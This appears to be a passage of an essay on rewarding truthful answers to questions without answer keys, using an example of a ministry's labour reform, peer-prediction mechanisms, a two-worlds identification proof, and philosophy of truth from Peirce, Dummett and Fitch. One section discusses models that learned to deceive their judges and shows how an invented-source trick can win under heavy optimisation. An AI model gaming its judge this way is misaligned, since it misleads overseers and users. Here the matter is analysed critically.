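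The test is easier to interpret for claims about what governments should do than for claims about the labour reform. Whether the reform reduced unemployment is a question of fact, so strong evidence could justify a confident answer. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic because the two kinds of text are so different. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model or models that reason before answering, and today's best models are far more capable than Llama 3.1. The results are good evidence against relying on these particular methods, but weaker evidence against the general hope that truthfulness carries over from questions that can be checked.

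### What would count as evidence

A useful test needs questions on which the true answer differs from the answer that a likely substitute for truth would give. Suppose a developer tests a method on 500 settled policy questions, and the answer that one political side prefers is correct for 450 of them. A method that always followed that side would score 90% overall but get all of the other 50 questions wrong.

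The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for questions on which the experts were wrong, the popular view was wrong, or the answer was unwelcome to one political side. High accuracy on all three kinds would support the hope that truthfulness carries over to questions that cannot be checked, especially if the training questions were easier and about other subjects. For example, the developer could train a model on the one-year effects of reforms and test it on ten-year effects that are known but do not appear in its training text. If accuracy collapsed on any of the three kinds, the model would probably have learned to give the expert, popular or politically welcome answer instead of the true one.

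The test should also include questions that the available evidence cannot settle. If a method assigns 90% confidence to its answers on these but only half are right, there is little reason to trust its confidence on open questions, however accurate it is on easy ones.

Some failures can be detected without an answer key. The ministry could tell the model that a coin toss decided a professor's opinion about the reform, then ask the question once with each opinion. The coin toss carries no information about the reform, so if the model's answer changes, it is following the professor. An unchanged answer rules out only one of the many things the model could be doing instead of answering truthfully.

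No such check can confirm that an answer to the open question is true. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could fail without anyone noticing, because people would most want to use it where they have no correct answers to compare it with. A model that had learned what one political party believes about labour reforms could give the ministry the same confident "yes" as one that had learned the truth.

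## Is truth on contested questions beyond any reward in principle?

Sceptics can turn the failures of particular rewards into a general argument:

1. To optimise for something, whether by paying people or by training a model, an organiser needs a score that somebody can calculate.
2. On a question without an answer key, no score that anybody can calculate depends on the truth.
3. So nobody can optimise for true answers to such questions.

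Optimisation needs a score. The ministry can't pay a bonus that it can't calculate, and a training procedure can't improve a model without a way to rank its answers. But this limits only what people can optimise for. An economist may still tell the truth because she is honest, and a model may still answer truthfully because of what it learned from other questions.

The claim that no calculable score depends on the truth is ambiguous. The formula for the ministry's payments can't use the truth about the labour reform as an input, because nobody knows it. But a score can vary with something that isn't in its formula, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. A large sincere panel with evidence about the reform will report "yes" far more often if it worked than if it didn't, so payments based on the panel's reports also vary with the truth.

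So the claim is false whenever respondents have real evidence and report it. Sceptics can still make a weaker claim, that nobody can tell from the reports alone whether those reports depend on the truth. This weaker claim is correct and has a short proof.

### Two worlds with the same reports

In the first world, as in the example so far, 10% of reforms work and each economist's signal is independently right with probability 0.8.

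In the second world, 10% of reforms also work, but one reform in ten coincides with a change in how the statistics office counts the unemployed, which makes the reform look successful. With probability 0.8, each signal matches whether the counting method changed. These changes are unrelated to whether the reforms work, so the economists' evidence is too. The economists have never heard of the changes. In both worlds they are sincere and believe they live in the first.

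Suppose y out of n panellists report a "yes" signal. In the first world, any particular set of such reports has the probability

0.1 × 0.8ʸ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ʸ + 0.9 × 0.2ʸ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ʸ

In the first world, the formula's first term covers reforms that worked and its second covers those that did not. In the second world the formula is the same, but the first term covers reforms that coincided with a new count and the second covers the rest. Each possible set of reports is therefore as likely in one world as in the other. A payment rule bases payments only on the reports and perhaps a random draw, so the payments also have the same distribution in both worlds. This means no rule can pay the economists in the first world more for having evidence about the truth.

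Asking the panel more questions doesn't help. An economist with a given signal does the same calculation in both worlds, so she reaches the same belief about the reform and her predictions about her colleagues are equally good. The Bayesian truth serum, the surprisingly popular rule and the self-resolving market give the same results in the two worlds. Nobody has lied, coordinated or swapped labels, so a mechanism could eliminate every untruthful equilibrium and still have this problem.

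Yet the reports are worth far more in the first world. If 16 out of 20 panellists say "yes", the odds that the reform worked are

(0.1 / 0.9) × 4¹⁶ / 4⁴ ≈ 1.9 million to one

in the first world. In the second, the probability is still 10%.

People often sincerely share the same false belief. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes a US survey in which people estimated, on average, that 29% of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. The correct figure is below 1%. Respondents had no obvious reason to lie, and anyone scored against the average answer would have scored higher by saying 29% than by giving the correct figure.

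### Why predictions help only sometimes

Prelec and colleagues prove a related result about votes and confidence, which their Philadelphia and Columbia questions illustrate. For any signals and beliefs the organiser observes, and any answer she picks, there is a set of background assumptions under which that answer is correct and respondents would have reported exactly the same things.

Their construction gives these figures for the labour reform:

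| | The reform worked | The reform did not work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability that it worked | 10% | 26.5% |
| Chance of a "yes" signal if it worked | 80% | 98.5% |
| Chance of a "yes" signal if it did not | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the panel with a "yes" signal | 80% | 80% |
| Belief that it worked after a "yes" signal | 31% | 31% |
| Belief that it worked after a "no" signal | 3% | 3% |
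| Average prediction of the share with a "yes" signal | 35% | 85% |

The signals and beliefs fit both columns, but the predictions do not. In the first column, "yes" is more common than the panel predicted, and in the second it is less common, so the surprisingly popular rule picks the correct answer in both.

The rule assumes that the economists know how common "yes" signals are in each case. *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom* (Prelec and McCoy, 2022) makes the same assumption. In the world with the changed statistics, the economists are wrong about how common these signals are, so nothing in their predictions can correct the mistake. According to Prelec's slides, the truth serum has the same restriction. Its scores rank respondents by how much probability they give to the truth only if the distribution of signals is enough to establish a single true answer.

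Econometricians call this an identification problem, a term that *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) also uses. The data fit more than one explanation, and collecting more of the same data doesn't show which one is correct.

### What breaks the tie

A few outside checks can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose the ministry tries some reforms that 16 out of 20 panellists endorsed and finds out whether they work. In the first world almost all such reforms work, and in the second only one in ten does. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first world by about ten, so two successes multiply them by about a hundred. A single failure practically rules out the first world.

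Real mistakes are harder to detect because they usually correlate somewhat with the truth. If half of the reforms that looked successful because of the new count had really worked, each success would favour the first world by only a factor of two. The checked reforms must also resemble the contested one. If the statistics office changed its methods only last year, checking older reforms would not help.

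Evidence from a source that doesn't share the panel's mistake can also distinguish the two worlds. For example, the ministry might have payroll-tax records that give the right answer for 80% of reforms and don't depend on the official unemployment count. Among the reforms the panel strongly endorses, the records would support a "yes" about 80% of the time in the first world and 26% of the time in the second. But the ministry has to know already that the records are informative and that their errors are independent of the panel's, and it can't learn either fact by asking the panel.

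If the ministry has neither, it can make an assumption about how errors arise. Most of the theorems in favour of peer-based rewards assume that respondents' errors are unrelated once the true answer is given, which rules out the second world without any investigation. Such assumptions can work well in practice. McCoy and Prelec (2016) used a simple model of how people make judgements, without correct answers or records of past performance, and improved a group's accuracy on questions from art prices to skin lesions. Market prices and biopsies can show whether the model works on these subjects. The assumption is least likely to hold, and hardest to test, on contested questions. In the humanities, language models' peer prediction scores were almost unrelated to accuracy.

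Optimisation can therefore aim at the truth on a question without an answer key, but only with information from outside the reports, and the result is only as good as that information.

### Does science rely on the same assumptions?

If the need for such an assumption ruled out all knowledge of the truth, it would also rule out much of physics. Investigators measuring the speed of light had no known correct value to check their results against. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce lists some of the ways they measured it, including observing transits of Venus and eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and using the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. He writes that their results may differ at first but move towards one value as each investigator improves his method.

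The two-worlds proof also applies to these measurements. If every method had the same error, they would converge on the wrong number. Physicists trust the result because methods as different as observing eclipses of distant moons and using mirrors in a laboratory are unlikely to have the same error, but this is also an assumption about how errors arise.

However, physicists can support the assumption in ways that a ministry can't. They can test a clock or a mirror separately, change one part of the apparatus and repeat the measurement as often as they like. The ministry can't rerun the economy without the reform, and its economists read the same journals and use the same official statistics. A reward also gives people and models a reason to change their answers, whereas instruments have no incentive to agree with each other.

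### What is easy to measure

This last difference matters because optimisation can weaken a connection between score and truth that was real at the start. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate between models, made a broader version of this claim in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises it, easily measured goals are easier to optimise than others, and the gap is much larger for machine-learning models than for people and human institutions. On this account, as AI becomes more powerful, it will pursue easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want. A judge's approval is easy to measure and truth often isn't, so the models that learned to deceive their judges fit this description.

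The critic doubts that this outcome is likely enough to worry about, but considers none of the three objections decisive. One possible reply is that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure need not do harm. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its accuracy and its polish, which are unrelated and have the same bell-shaped distribution. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers, its accuracy is on average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the average rises to 2.3.

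The reply fails if a trick can greatly raise an answer's score without making it more accurate, because more optimisation can then make the chosen answers worse. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a trick, such as an invented source, that adds ten standard deviations to its score. With ten answers to choose from, the trick rarely appears, and the highest-scoring answer's accuracy averages about 1.0. With 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring one almost always contains the trick, and its average accuracy falls to about 0.8.

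Developers can also improve a measure when they notice a trick, or stop optimising before tricks dominate. Both remedies require someone to notice the tricks, which is difficult if the score is the only evidence. Christiano's claim describes a strong tendency rather than an impossibility, and occasional outside checks are the best protection against that tendency.

### Can a truth be beyond all verification?

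The two-worlds proof assumes that the reform either worked or did not, even if nobody can ever find out. Realists about truth accept that a claim can be true even if no possible evidence could establish it. Wright (1976) sets out one argument for this view in *Truth-Conditions and Criteria*. Scientific thinking depends on universal laws that cover infinitely many cases, so nobody could conclusively establish that such a law is true. We accept laws because they pass tests, but according to the realist, we recognise these as tests only because we already understand what would make the law true. The conditions for verifying a law must therefore differ from the conditions for its truth.

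The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the opposing view, semantic anti-realism, on which every truth is verifiable. One argument for it concerns how people learn language and show that they understand it. Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Anti-Realism*, points out that someone can show that she knows when a sentence is justified by responding appropriately to circumstances she can detect. The anti-realist asks how this ability could amount to understanding a condition that might hold without anyone being able to detect it. For example, an economist can show that she knows what counts as evidence for "the reform worked", but the anti-realist asks what else she could do to show that she grasps a fact beyond all evidence.

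Realists usually accept bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. But Wright (1981) notes in *Dummett and Revisionism* that bivalence alone does not imply that some truths might be unverifiable. If we accept bivalence for statements we may be unable to decide, we must admit that we cannot guarantee that every true statement is decidable. To conclude that some true statements might actually be undecidable, we would have to infer "possibly not P" from "we cannot guarantee that P". That inference is suspect in the intuitionistic logic that many anti-realists prefer. So the ministry can treat the question as having a yes-or-no answer without settling the whole dispute between realists and anti-realists.

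Anti-realism also offers only a limited defense of peer-based rewards, because verifiable truth is a much higher standard than agreement among a panel. If no possible evidence could settle whether the reform worked, an anti-realist can say that the reward isn't missing any fact. But the economists misled by the changed statistics are wrong even by an anti-realist's standards, because someone could discover the mistake in the statistics office's files.

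The same is true of Peirce's view, which defines truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He means the opinion that investigation would reach if it went on long enough, perhaps after another species had taken it up. He allows that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, and says that this would not make it true. A payment that depends on what 20 economists say this year can therefore reward answers that are badly wrong by his definition.

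Peirce also considers facts that seem lost forever, such as forgotten details of history. He replies that we have no right to assume a meaningful question would remain unanswered if we investigated it long enough, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of. This expresses hope but does not show that evidence about every past event still exists.

Peirce's treatment of untested objects is a bigger problem for the question about the labour reform. Suppose a diamond forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. Peirce says it would not be false to call that diamond soft, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact" but of how best to arrange the facts. What unemployment would have been without the reform is the same kind of question. If he were right, there would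 be no truth about it to reward.

That is hard to accept about policy. When a government introduces a reform in regions chosen by lottery, the other regions provide evidence of what would have happened, on average, without it. If there were no fact for this evidence to be about, ordinary experiments would be hard to explain. We can reasonably treat the ministry's question as factual.

### Fitch's argument

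The logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof in 1963 that threatens the idea that every truth is knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to an anonymous referee report of 1945, whose author turned out to be Alonzo Church. Applied to the labour reform, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the reform worked and nobody ever knows that it did.
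2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this entire statement.
3. She would then know the first part, that the reform worked.
4. She would also know the second part, so it would be true that nobody ever knows that the reform worked.
5. She would therefore both know and not know that it worked, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to any truth that nobody ever knows. With K for "somebody at some time knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the result is

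if p → ◇Kp for every p, then p → Kp for every p

Anyone who holds that all truths can be known must therefore accept that each truth is known by somebody at some time, which almost nobody believes.

Church himself thought the argument could be resisted at step 3, which assumes that anyone who knows two things together also knows each of them separately. He objected that "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, consider this a strong objection. They also find that later versions of the argument, by Timothy Williamson and David Chalmers, avoid the assumption only by making others that are equally disputable. Still, they offer new arguments against the view that every truth is knowable.

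Defenders of that view have also replied using intuitionistic logic, in which the proof shows that no truth is unknown but not that every truth is known. But the Encyclopedia notes a consequence that seems false for ordinary facts: if nobody ever knows that something is true, then it isn't true. The ministry could then conclude that its reform had failed simply because nobody would ever know that it had worked.

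Dorothy Edgington suggested that people in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. Somebody there might know that the reform worked in our world and that nobody here knows it. Williamson objected that it is unclear how their thoughts could be about our world in particular.

Neil Tennant instead limits the claim to statements that someone could know without contradiction. Critics call this restriction arbitrary, but it shows that the proof has little bearing on labour reforms. Somebody could know "The reform worked" without contradiction. The proof rules out knowledge only of statements such as "The reform worked, and nobody will ever know that it did." It doesn't settle whether some facts are unknowable because of their subject matter.

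Fitch's statement sets a strict limit on answer keys. A prediction market on "the reform worked, and nobody will ever know that it did" could resolve as "no" if somebody found out whether the reform worked, but it could never resolve as "yes". A forecaster who is paid only when the question resolves should therefore report a probability of zero even if she thinks the statement is probably true, like the expert who forecasts her own employer's bankruptcy.

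### Questions of value

When the ministry asks whether its reform was fair, it faces a further dispute about what, if anything, could make the answer true. The main positions would give a reward different aims:

| View | What would make "The reform was fair" true | What a reward could aim at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral realism | A moral fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion | The truth, if people's moral judgements track that fact |
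| Relativism | The standards of a person or society | A correct account of those standards |
| Expressivism | No independent fact, because the sentence expresses approval | A sincere expression of approval or disapproval |
| Error theory | Nothing, because there are no moral facts | Recognition that the claim is not true |

Moral realists face the two-worlds problem in its hardest form. They think an entire society can sincerely share a moral mistake, so they can't treat agreement as proof. They also have no settled moral questions that all sides would accept as spot checks, and philosophers dispute what would count as an independent source of moral evidence. They can still make assumptions about errors. For example, if self-interest distorts judgement, the ministry could give more weight to people who neither gained nor lost from the reform, though this would not correct a prejudice that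 those people also share.

Fitch's 1963 paper was about value, not knowledge. He wanted to protect an analysis on which something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make her desire it. On such a view, whether a hotel is good for a guest depends partly on what she would want if she knew more. She could therefore answer sincerely and still be wrong, for example because she knows nothing about the fire exits.

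Organisers of most surveys don't need a theory of value. A ministry that wants to know how many citizens consider a reform fair is asking a personal question in Prelec's sense, like how someone would vote in a referendum. Each citizen's sincere answer is therefore true unless she is mistaken about her own opinion.

Such answers can sometimes be tested against later behaviour. In an unpublished study that Prelec describes, researchers asked thousands of Americans before an election how likely they were to vote for each party or not to vote. They compared these probabilities with what the respondents later said they had done. The fifth of respondents with the lowest truth serum scores were poorly calibrated, so the scores helped to identify less credible answers. An opinion about fairness that never leads to action cannot be tested this way.

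Prelec has also applied the method to philosophy itself, using votes and predictions from about 2,000 philosophers on 30 disputed theses. He estimated that the odds objectivists (apparently about aesthetic value) gave to the truth were 2.56 times those given by subjectivists, and that the odds non-physicalists about the mind gave to it were 1.29 times those given by physicalists. The ratios can be read this way only if philosophers' opinions contain enough evidence to settle the questions. A fashion in graduate teaching could produce the same votes and predictions.

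### Verdicts for the six kinds of question

The argument from optimisation fails as a general claim, because the obstacle differs from one kind of question to another:

| Example | Is there a truth to reward? | What a reward can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people will pandemics kill in the next hundred years? | Yes | Accurate forecasts, if payment can wait. Until then, only forecasts as good as the panel that replaces the outcome |
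| Did the labour reform cause the fall in unemployment? | Yes, unless Peirce was right about untested diamonds | The truth about the average effect of similar reforms, if lotteries are possible. For this reform, only what its evidence and the assumptions about errors support |
| What share of a city's residents is infected? | Yes | The truth, with random checks |
| Is this post misinformation? | Yes, if the definition is precise and the facts are clear. Otherwise perhaps not | Careful use of a stated definition. The truth about the underlying facts only with independent evidence |
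| Is this hotel good? Was the reform fair? | Each guest's own opinion of the hotel. For fairness, philosophers disagree | Sincere answers. No known reward can be shown to favour moral truth |
| Is a sentence that calls itself a lie true? | Perhaps not | The answer "neither", but only if the organiser has already decided that it is correct |
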